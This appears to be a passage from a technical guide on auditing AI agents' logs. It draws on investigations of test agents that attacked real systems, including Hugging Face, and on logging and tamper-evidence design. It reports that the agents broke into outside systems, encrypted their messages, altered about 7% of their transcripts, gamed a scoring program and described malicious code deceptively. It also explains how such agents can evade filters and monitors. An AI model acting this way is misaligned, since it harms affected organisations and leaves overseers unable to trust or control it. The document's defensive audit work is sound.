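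The other two investigations concern a single incident. Earlier in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated using its own logs and the part of the agents' logs it could recover. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged on an improvised message board.

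### Finding all the logs

The logs an auditor needs depend on the audit question. To find out whether any agent in the invented month deleted production data or changed production access rights without approval, an auditor needs the transcripts, the database's audit log and the records of who approved what. A question like "Did the agents behave well?" is too vague to establish which logs to collect. According to Kirgis and colleagues, missing context is the most common obstacle to this kind of analysis. For example, a reviewer can't judge whether an agent broke an instruction if the log leaves out the instructions.

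Anthropic's July scan covered the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, it relied on an AI agent to do the searching. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. They scanned the missing set and found the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

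The scan never received that transcript, so a better scanner wouldn't have helped. Choosing the right transcripts to scan was also hard, because Claude was told in all four tests' prompts that it had no internet access, when a configuration error had given it access. An auditor who selects logs by how a system was meant to work will leave out the runs where it worked differently. It is safer to include every run and then filter for signs of access.

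A company also can't rely on complaints to reveal what its search missed. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

The simplest way to check an archive for missing logs is to compare it with a list from another source. Suppose the scheduler that starts the agents recorded 52,000 runs in one month, and the archive contains 51,200. The auditor then knows that 800 runs are missing and can look for what they have in common.

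METR also measured how much of the activity its transcripts covered. OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search, and a larger sample suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

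OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had selected with a simple search for the board's address. Some were already in the first set. METR repeated the test with 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the dataset contained a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The rest was missing mostly because some transcripts stopped early and others had lost entries when an agent's environment reset.

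With one failure in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so "well over 95%" slightly overstates the result. This is still the best coverage check in the three investigations, and it is easy to repeat. An auditor can take 100 random deletions from the database's own log and look for the agent run behind each. The check can't detect activity that never reached the second record. METR's agents also communicated through other channels, although its scans suggested that these carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

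### Reading a sample by hand

Dubois and colleagues warn that people are tempted to rush or skip this step. They recommend combining random transcripts with deliberately chosen ones, such as runs that had error messages, nearly hit a limit or succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Reading only the start and end of some transcripts lets a reviewer cover more of them. For the invented month, the deliberate choices would include runs with write access to production and those where the agent's summary was much shorter than its list of commands.

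In their worked example, they removed empty and incomplete runs before starting, which is reasonable for comparing test scores but doesn't suit an audit. A run that crashed halfway may be the one that dropped the customer table, and an empty log may mean that the logging failed, so both should stay in the archive.

Reviewers read transcripts to turn a vague question into conditions that a scanner can apply, a process Kirgis and colleagues call a funnel. They look for confusing cases and add a condition to settle each one. After reading 50 transcripts, "deletion without approval" might become "a command that removed production data and ran without an error, with no earlier message from a person agreeing to that deletion". The confusing cases also make good test examples later.

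### Writing and validating the scanner

After their keyword search for refusals failed, Dubois and colleagues gave a language model four categories, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. They ran it on ten transcripts, then on ten more, and corrected the prompt as problems appeared. In the early runs, the model sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of grading the transcript. They also advise asking for an explanation before the verdict, requiring line references, and including an "other" category for unexpected cases.

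On 400 samples, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused. But when the researchers reviewed the results, they found that some agents had abandoned the task, claiming it was impossible, and the definitions didn't cover this. The score measured agreement with labels based on an incomplete definition, so even a nearly perfect score didn't guarantee that the definition was right.

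The researchers then widened one of the definitions. After any change like this, the scanner needs a new test on transcripts not used in the revision. Refusals are also fairly common and often explicit, so a scanner for unapproved deletions will probably score lower.

Kirgis and colleagues report a less favorable result. They looked for faulty tasks in a test where agents act as airline customer service staff. A task could be faulty, for instance, because its official answer broke the airline's policy. People checked all 50 tasks and judged 25 faulty. The researchers also used two language models to look for faulty tasks.

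| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Separate manual review at Amazon | 24 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The models missed very few faulty tasks, but about a third of their flags were wrong, so they are better suited to listing tasks for people to check than to deciding which ones are faulty. The reference labels were uncertain too, as the Amazon row shows. The two manual reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa 0.64), so some of the models' "wrong" flags may have been defensible. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

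### Filtering in two stages

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including any of those runs.

For the wider search, Anthropic gathered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and searched them in two stages. The first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

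The first stage was well chosen because it looked for something this kind of incident could hardly happen without. A filter for words like "attack" would have depended on how each model described its work. For the invented month, the equivalent filter would pass every action taken while the agent had a connection that could change production. If it passed 2% of the 1,000,000 actions, the second stage would cost about $260 at the earlier price of 1.3 cents per action, instead of about $13,000 for all of them.

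The second stage can't recover anything that the first one discards. If the filter passes 98% of the 50 high-stakes actions and the second stage recognises 90% of those, the search finds about 44. A loose filter is therefore worth using, even though it gives the second stage more transcripts to read and people more false alarms to check. If the second stage read all 9.2 million transcripts, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would leave people about 9,200 to check.

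Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of the whole search, like the seeded events in the previous section. But a search that finds all four could still have a recall as low as 47%. The company also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an incident of an unfamiliar kind. The result is good evidence that such incidents were very rare, but weaker evidence that there were only four.

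Encoded text can get past any filter that looks for words. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents split up and encrypted many of the instructions they sent, and searching such text for `DROP TABLE` would find nothing. The filter should pass long unreadable strings to the second stage instead of discarding them.

The model in the second stage may also refuse to read the logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into similar blocks until OpenAI gave it access without them. Companies should test their chosen model on realistic logs before an incident, and count a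 transcript as unsearched if the model refuses to read it.

### Grouping and counting the findings

Hugging Face's AI agents used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

The company's later technical timeline describes the sources more fully. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, an average of just under three per cluster. Most of the evidence came from logs on an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Investigators matched the log entries to shell commands, then compared them with Hugging Face's own records from its data-processing machines and API.

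The 17,600 actions are a minimum. The investigators recovered only some of the logs from the outside server and deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted instructions. An action missing from the recovered logs could still appear in Hugging Face's own records if it reached the company's systems, but otherwise there might be no trace of it.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists daily totals, with 7,677 of the actions, or 44%, on 11 July. Messages on the agents' board also peaked that day, according to METR. The two counts come from different logs, so their agreement is some evidence that neither dataset is missing many records from the middle of the period.

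The two investigations also differ on how many agents took part. The timeline's summary refers to the intruder as a single agent, whereas METR estimates that there were about 700. A list of commands doesn't show how many agents issued them unless each entry identifies its agent.

METR used two methods to sort the messages before counting them. The first matched text patterns. Agents often began a message with a conventional word such as "ASK", "HOLD" or "RESULT", so patterns could assign many messages to types such as questions, coordination and results. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, of which 1,048,169 were fragments of 5,855 files. Counting every entry would have made file-sharing appear to be 87% of all activity, even though most of the distinct items were short messages.

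METR tested the file category by reassembling the fragments. It decoded 4,489 files completely, and the other 1,366 showed clear signs of being incomplete or damaged. For the other categories, it checked samples for mistakes but didn't have time to examine every pattern. It left 81,751 entries uncategorised because looser patterns would have added more errors. This was sensible for the same reason that a parser should mark an action as unresolved instead of guessing.

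Patterns couldn't show which project a message belonged to, since that depended on what its author was doing. The second method therefore started from the transcripts:

1. A language model read each section of a transcript and picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read.
2. It summarised each message using the surrounding text.
3. A program matched the messages that some agents wrote with those that others read.
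4. Another model sorted the results into 56 narrow categories, which the investigators combined into broader ones.

This produced about 110,000 messages, far more than the board contained. METR thinks some were duplicates, but more were messages the agents had tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. The method had counted attempts as completed actions, which the status field described earlier would have prevented.

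The classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the program that scored the agents' tests. METR merged these two broad categories in its charts to avoid false precision. The merged figure is more trustworthy than two unreliable ones, but it doesn't measure tampering alone, so METR ran a separate scan for that.

### Checking findings in the raw log

METR's team of three had six days on site and over a thousand very long transcripts, so it delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scanned every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, then wrote reports. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. METR estimates it used about $400,000 of API credits.

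The reports contained serious errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A scan for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, but only three to six were real. METR expects that other errors remain.

The AI analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's report didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analyst to review the case, and that analyst suggested that the first report might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. A second AI opinion is therefore a poor substitute for reading the log, particularly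 when both opinions come from the same model.

METR says that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have read so much in the time available. The practical compromise is to have AI analysts find passages and people read the ones behind every important claim. METR tried to do this but couldn't always, because many messages made little sense without long stretches of surrounding text.

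Some parts of the analysis, such as the timing of actions, were easier to verify. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example by running the `date` command. It tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

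That test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and METR warns of similar errors near the start and end of transcripts. METR also obtained the true times of 20 actions from OpenAI, which confirmed that typical errors were small. An auditor could rely on these estimates to order events an hour apart, but not two commands in the same minute.

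Human checks can also fail. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flaws in some environments used to train models, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. Anthropic says the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have, and it is now tightening its rules for dismissing flags. An audit can guard against such mistakes by requiring a reason and a line number for every dismissal and having a second person check a sample of them.

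The strongest verification uses a record that the agent didn't write. Hugging Face could compare commands in the agents' logs with their effects on its own machines, which neither Anthropic nor METR could do from transcripts alone.

### Relying on the agent's own account

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. The explanation was plausible because the prompts had described the environment as a simulation, and the models often called it one in their written reasoning.

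The later assessment withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. The company had tested the explanation in several ways, mainly on the run by a model called Claude Mythos 5:

- It restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
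- It showed individual tool outputs to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.
- It questioned the model about possible harm. The answers were inconsistent, and the model admitted more when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

If the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its actions. The company now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. The result shows that the written reasoning was a poor explanation of the behaviour, but it doesn't establish what the model actually believed, and the company calls its evidence from inside the model weak.

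The same reasoning can mislead a scanner. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The reasoning is still worth scanning, since signs of intent often appear there before any action, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. A better approach is to run one scanner on the commands and outputs alone and another on the full transcript, then have a person read the cases where the two disagree.

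Claims about motive in the OpenAI case deserve the same caution. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that most were more interested in how the scoring worked. METR had better evidence, but much of it was text the agents wrote, and its investigators didn't have time to check the AI analysts' labels carefully. They also couldn't run restart experiments like Anthropic's on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

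In most audits, the auditor can report what an agent did and wrote without settling what it believed. For the dropped customer table, they can say that the agent connected to `db-live` at line 212, dropped the table at line 241 and described the work as a staging cleanup at line 243.

### Recording what nobody searched

The three investigations were strong in different places.

| | Anthropic | Hugging Face | METR |
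|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 141,000 runs, then 481 million transcripts | About 17,600 recovered actions | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Check on coverage | The wider search found all four known incidents again | Comparison with the company's own platform logs | 99 of 100 random messages traced to an agent |
| Verification | Close study of three incidents, with restart experiments | Commands matched to records on the affected systems | Spot checks by people, and 20 known times from OpenAI |
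| Main limits | Few known incidents to test the search on; less study of the fourth | Missing logs and some undeciphered instructions | Unreliable AI analysts; dates and data set by OpenAI |

METR's coverage figure is the most convincing because it comes from a random sample of a separate record. Hugging Face had the best evidence of what the agents' actions did to its systems. Anthropic searched by far the most, but it measured its search only against incidents it already knew about. It has since agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation, including access to transcripts from outside the incident period.

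METR is also the most open about what it left out, which lets readers see which conclusions might change with more work. Its investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents were using similar message boards in May and compromised more of its systems after 13 July. METR lists several scans whose results its team had no time to read properly. It also notes that altered transcripts could have escaped its checks, a problem the next section discusses.

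A report on the invented month should be just as specific. Its list of gaps might read:

- The archive has no logs for 800 of the 52,000 runs.
- The filter discarded 980,000 actions. Reviewers read a random 3,000 of these and found no high-stakes actions, which still leaves room for about 980.
- The database's audit log has a four-day gap, so nobody could confirm deletions on those days.
- The model refused to read 140 transcripts, and people have read 60 of them.

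## Designing logs that support a later audit

Most gaps like these date from when the company set up its logging. A company can fix a parser and run it again, but it can't parse an entry that its software never wrote or rely on one that an agent could have edited.

### Where to record an agent's actions

Most agent logging happens in the agent's runtime, where developers add wrappers or callbacks that write an entry whenever the agent calls a model or a tool. These entries include context such as the run, the instruction and the agent that delegated the task, but they cover only what passes through the runtime. If the agent runs `python cleanup.py`, the runtime records that the shell call succeeded but not which files the script deleted.

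A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, records every call that goes through it and can block calls. It misses anything the agent does by another route, such as a shell command that contacts the database directly.

Logging from the operating system is harder to bypass. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built on eBPF, a Linux feature for running small, safe programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of probes reads the traffic between the agent and the model while it is plain text in the encryption library. Another records the programs that start, the files they open and the network connections they make. The monitor follows every program the agent starts, and every program those start in turn.

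If an agent runs `python cleanup.py`, AgentSight would record that Python started, opened the script and connected to the live database's address. It probably wouldn't record the SQL if the script sent it through a database library, because that wouldn't start a new program. The database's own log is the best place to find `DROP TABLE customers`.

Zheng and colleagues timed a coding agent on three tasks, running each task three times with the AgentSight monitor and three times without it. With the monitor, the agent took 0.4% longer to compile code, 3.4% longer to study a repository and 4.9% longer to write code. The largest difference was about 4.4 seconds, on a task that took about two minutes. These figures are rough because an agent's speed varies from run to run, but they suggest that the slowdown is small.

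In another test, a hidden instruction on a web page led an agent to send its machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model recognised the attack. Because the test used only one planted attack, it can't measure how often the system would miss other attacks or raise false alarms.

| Capture point | Records well | Often misses | Main cost |
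|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Instructions, messages, tool calls | What scripts and child programs do | Upkeep whenever the framework changes |
| Tool gateway | Calls, arguments, decisions to allow or block | Actions that take another route | Every tool has to go through it |
| Operating system | Programs, files, network connections | Purpose of an action, SQL sent by a script | Large numbers of events, slight slowdown |
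| Target system | The change itself | Which run caused it, and why | A separate log for each system |

No single capture point is enough, but few systems combine several. Wang and colleagues compared 16 approaches to agent logging. Most of them work inside the agent's software. The survey describes four that capture events at a boundary and names only two that combine boundary events with detailed context from inside the agent.

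Permissions are another weak point, and the survey names three of the 16 approaches as recording them. Permissions are harder to log than inputs, outputs and timings, which pass through the software anyway, because someone has to look up a permission and attach it to the action.

An auditor often can't look up an action's authorization later, because permissions change. Authority may also be spread across several parties. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that the user who requested a task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the login and the service that receives the call may all be distinct. They recommend deciding authorization separately for each tool call. That is also the best time to record the authorization, because the component that makes the decision already has the request, the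 login's rights and any approval.

### Joining the records and using their disagreements

The easiest way to join records from different places is to give each tool call an identifier and pass it along. The runtime can put the identifier in the environment of every program the call starts. The PostgreSQL database lets a client set an application name and can print it in the log, so if the client uses the identifier as that name, the log entry for a deletion could show which call it came from.

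An agent with shell access could remove or change that name. A separate short-lived database login for each run is harder to fake, because the database checks the login.

AgentSight links model responses to system events without shared identifiers. It relies on three clues, which are which program started which, matching text such as a file name, and timing within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. Timing is the weakest clue because two agents on one machine can easily act within the same half-second, and a script may run for ten minutes before deleting anything. Zheng and colleagues overstate the method's reliability when they say the three clues together establish cause definitively.

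When joined records disagree, the joining program should keep both versions and create a mismatch record for a person to review. These are some disagreements that could arise for the dropped table:

| Runtime's log | Database's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE customers` | No deletion | The command failed, reached another database, or fell in a gap in the database's log |
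| `python cleanup.py` | `DROP TABLE customers` | The script dropped the table |
| No entry | `DROP TABLE customers` | The agent used an unlogged route, or someone else used its login |
| `DROP TABLE scratch_9` | `DROP TABLE customers` | The program joined the wrong entries, or someone altered a log |

If the program kept only the database's version, the record of the deletion would be correct, but nobody would learn that the agent had an unlogged route to production.

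### Checking for missing entries

A search that finds no deletions is reassuring only if the log is complete. The server-log design by He and Yu includes several checks for completeness. Each program numbers its entries in order, and a collector rejects any batch that doesn't continue from the previous one. Counters show how many entries a program had to drop. Every search returns a status with its results: complete, truncated, tampered or gap. An auditor can then distinguish a day when little happened from a day when the logging failed.

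Numbering the entries in an agent log in order lets an auditor spot missing ones. If the entries in a run go from 211 to 212 to 214, entry 213 is missing. The numbering also needs a label that changes whenever the program restarts, or a second "entry 1" will look like a duplicate.

Each run's log needs a start marker and an end marker that gives the total number of entries. Sequence numbers alone don't show whether the last entries are missing, because a log that stops at entry 212 has no gap in its numbering. A run without an end marker crashed, lost its last entries or is still going. A run with no log at all will show up only in another system's list of runs, such as the scheduler's.

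The log must also include denied calls. The gateway should number each call when the agent requests it, before deciding whether to allow it, so that an unlogged denial leaves a gap in the numbering. If the gateway assigns numbers only when commands run, thirty blocked attempts to delete production data could be missing from the log without leaving a gap.

An auditor comparing logs from two systems needs to know how accurate their clocks are. Suppose a chat server records an approval at 14:02:12 and a database records the deletion at 14:02:11. If each clock could be two seconds off, the approval may have come before or after the deletion. Timestamps alone can't establish the order of events recorded less than four seconds apart on these systems. He and Yu store a measure of clock quality with each batch. Within a single source, sequence numbers show the order more reliably than timestamps.

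Finally, the company should keep the raw text so that a better parser can convert it again. To save money, one version of He and Yu's design holds free-form diagnostic text briefly on the server and sends it to permanent storage only after a change of state or a broken rule. This is reasonable for server diagnostics but less suitable for an agent's log. If nothing had gone wrong yet, it could discard the line that shows which database the agent had connected to.

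These checks apply only to events that reached the recorder. Khare, describing a tracing tool called AgentTrace, recommends that a report state both whether the stored events passed their checks and what the tool could not observe. A single "verified" badge would not show readers what the tool could not observe.

### A three-entry hash chain

The checks so far catch accidents, but someone who wants to hide a deletion can renumber the entries and correct the total. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, usually with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data gives a completely different hash.

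In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

`hash = SHA-256(entry's content + previous entry's hash)`

SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose hashes are 64 characters long when written out. The table uses invented four-character hashes for three entries from the running example.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connected to `db-live` | 0000 | 7c1e |
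| 2 | `DROP TABLE customers` | 7c1e | b40d |
| 3 | "Tidied up staging, removed the old tables" | b40d | 29fa |

If someone changes entry 2 to `DROP TABLE scratch_9`, a checker that recomputes the hash gets 5e83, which doesn't match the stored b40d. If the person also replaces the stored hash with 5e83, entry 3 still lists b40d as the previous hash, so the link breaks there. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks a link, because entry 3 would then follow an entry with the hash 7c1e.

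Deleting entry 3 leaves two consistent entries. Deleting entry 2 as well leaves a log that shows the agent connecting to the live database and then doing nothing.

The person can also rebuild the chain. After changing entry 2, they recompute its hash as 5e83, put that into entry 3 and recompute entry 3's hash as d617. Every link is valid again. They don't need a secret to do this, because anyone can run SHA-256.

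The remedy is to regularly send the number of entries and the latest hash to a witness outside the company's control. If the witness has recorded "3 entries, 29fa", a log with two entries is too short, and a rebuilt log ending in d617 has the wrong hash.

| Change | Chain alone | Chain and witness |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 only | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entry 2 only | Detected | Detected |
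| Swap entries 2 and 3 | Detected | Detected |
| Delete entry 3 | Missed | Detected |
| Edit entry 2 and rebuild the chain | Missed | Detected |
| Never record the deletion | Missed | Missed |

The witness protects only the entries written before its last update. If it last received a hash after entry 1, someone could still rewrite entries 2 and 3.

Halo-record, an open-source Python package, implements this design for agents. Its documentation, PyPI's *halo-record*, acknowledges that a company holding its own chain can delete a bad day's records and reseal the rest, or never write a record at all. It also acknowledges that a witness run by the company proves nothing to a customer. An outside witness can show only that nobody removed entries after it received their hash, so the documentation overstates what such a witness can do when it says that one establishes completeness.

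Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that the developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by selling a hosted witness service. He therefore has a commercial interest in arguing for outside witnesses, although the argument is correct. Most of the package's users so far are engineers and researchers trying it out.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. Its system records each action with its proposed arguments, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effect. It also stores the prompt shown to the approver, which would show what "fine by me" referred to. Other fields record the data the agent had read, the versions of its code and the agent that delegated the task.

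The recorder adds each event to a hash chain. After every 100 events, it also builds a Merkle tree, in which it hashes the events in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, called the root. An auditor can confirm that one event belongs to the batch with about seven hashes instead of all 100 events. The recorder combines each root with the value from the previous batch and posts the result to a public blockchain, which acts as the witness:

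`posted value = hash(batch root + previous posted value)`

The content of the events stays with the company. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often each version of the system detected the tampering.

| Change | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
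| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two conflicting versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The only changes the chain missed were to the last event, as in the three-entry example. The Merkle trees scored 100%, but an intruder who controls the machine could rebuild the local trees along with the chain. Only a copy held elsewhere would expose that.

Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and used 272 bytes per event, while the full system took 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes. The full system therefore adds about 27 microseconds per event, not the 48 given in the paper's summary. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch. For the 1,000,000 actions in the invented month, the full system would add five to six minutes of computing, most of it spent closing batches.

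At the paper's prices, posting a month of batches would cost about $23 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and nearly $69,000 on Ethereum itself. At 23 actions a minute, a batch fills in just over four minutes, so an intruder could rewrite roughly the last four minutes of the log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that an outside timestamping service may be simpler than a blockchain when both sides have agreed on one they trust. Most companies don't need a blockchain, which is most useful when two companies are already in dispute and never agreed on a witness. The study didn't test these alternatives against each other.

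The researchers also compared two ways of searching for policy checks. A text search returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so this demonstrates what dedicated fields can do but doesn't measure how much time investigators would save.

Completeness is explicitly not one of the system's goals. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making it harder for an action to bypass the recorder by running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove which code it is running, but they haven't built this.

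### Keeping agents away from their own audit record

METR found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A hash chain does not help if the text is already false when the recorder receives it, because the chain preserves false entries too. Agents must therefore not be able to write their own audit record.

The log entries that establish what an agent did have to come from software that the agent can't control. The agent's messages can also go into the log, labelled as its statements. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, suggest treating an agent the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. They examined four popular open-source agents, and all four enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. A log file protected only by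 such limits is at risk if malicious text takes over the agent.

The recorder should run under a different account from the agent, and preferably on a different machine. It should capture the agent's commands from the gateway or the operating system. The log store should accept new entries but refuse changes and deletions, and the agent should have no login that can change those settings. This matters for the operations agent in the running example because it manages servers and may well manage the one that stores its logs.

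By this standard, a package such as halo-record that runs inside the agent's software is convenient but insufficient on its own. However, it labels each record with how it was collected, so an auditor can give more weight to records collected outside the agent.

### Whether to store the model's reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether audit logs should include the reasoning that some models write before they act. This reasoning clearly helps auditors diagnose agents' behavior, since METR could not have investigated the agents' motives from a list of commands alone.

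Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the log. They argue that it varies between model providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging it. METR's experience supports the intellectual property concern. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30.

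Reasoning varies between models, which is a good reason not to base event records on it. But companies keep agents' messages, which also vary, so variation is a weak reason to discard the reasoning. Privacy is a stronger reason, because a model may repeat customers' details or passwords while it works through a task. If a contract forbids storing reasoning, the company can't keep it, and it should check for such a term before it gives an agent access to production.

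Where the contract allows it, a sensible compromise is to store reasoning only for runs that can change important systems, and to keep it separate from the event records, with tighter access and a shorter retention period. The log should also show whether the provider supplied the full reasoning, a summary or nothing, so that an auditor doesn't take an empty field to mean the agent had no plan. Even full reasoning is only the agent's own account and has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

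### Redaction and access

An archive of every command and tool output will contain passwords and personal data. Many tools remove these by matching patterns. Khare notes that pattern matching can delete harmless text and miss secrets in unfamiliar formats.

Redaction can also delete evidence. AgentTrace's patterns cover connection strings, the text a program uses to log in to a database. In the running example, such a string might contain both the password and the host name `db-live`. Removing the whole string would protect the password but destroy the only proof that the agent was in production. The filter should replace only the password with a marker, so that a parser doesn't treat the altered string as the original.

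Halo-record goes further and stores only hashes and redacted summaries of arguments. That protects customers well, but, as with the IETF draft described earlier, an auditor can't recover an unknown command from its hash.

Encryption is a better compromise for most text. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event's content with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only three keys. The chain covers only hashes of the content, so the company can destroy keys to make content unreadable without breaking the chain.

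The system derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch. Destroying one event's key doesn't protect that event while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave open whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law.

The people who run the agents should not be able to delete the logs. The system should also log every read of the archive, since the archive may be the company's most sensitive collection of data.

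### Retention and storage cost

The storage estimate below for the invented month is based on the token counts from the earlier cost example and an assumed four bytes per token.

| Data | Assumption for each action | Size for the month |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 600 tokens | 2.4 GB |
| Event records | 300 tokens | 1.2 GB |
| Tamper-evident entries | 512 bytes | 0.5 GB |
| Operating-system events | 10 events of 500 bytes | 5.0 GB |
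| Total | | 9.1 GB |

Amazon's log service charges $0.50 per gigabyte to take in data and $0.005 per gigabyte to search it, according to He and Yu. Taking in the month's data would cost about $4.55, and searching a year's data would cost about 55 cents. Storing the data typically adds a few cents per gigabyte each month. These costs are small compared with the $650 for converting the logs.

Saving every request to the model in full can multiply these figures, because each request repeats the earlier messages. In the invented month, which has about 19 actions per run, it would make the raw log roughly ten times larger. A better log saves each message once and refers to it afterwards.

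A company with a thousand times as many actions would pay about $4,550 a month to take in the data and about $45 for each search of a month's logs, so automated searches that run all day would become expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen's concern about the cost of logging everything is therefore realistic for the largest deployments, but it doesn't justify discarding commands at an ordinary company.

Privacy is a better reason to delete logs, but the retention period has to balance it against how long incidents can take to discover. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and staff found it in August, so a company that deleted transcripts after six months could have lost the evidence. A company could reasonably keep event records and hashes for several years, raw text from runs with production access for a year or more, and other raw text for less time. If anyone opens an investigation,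 automatic deletion of the relevant logs should stop.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation.

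Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their name. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. Financial institutions keep their logs under the rules for their own sector.

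These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and sets two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring.
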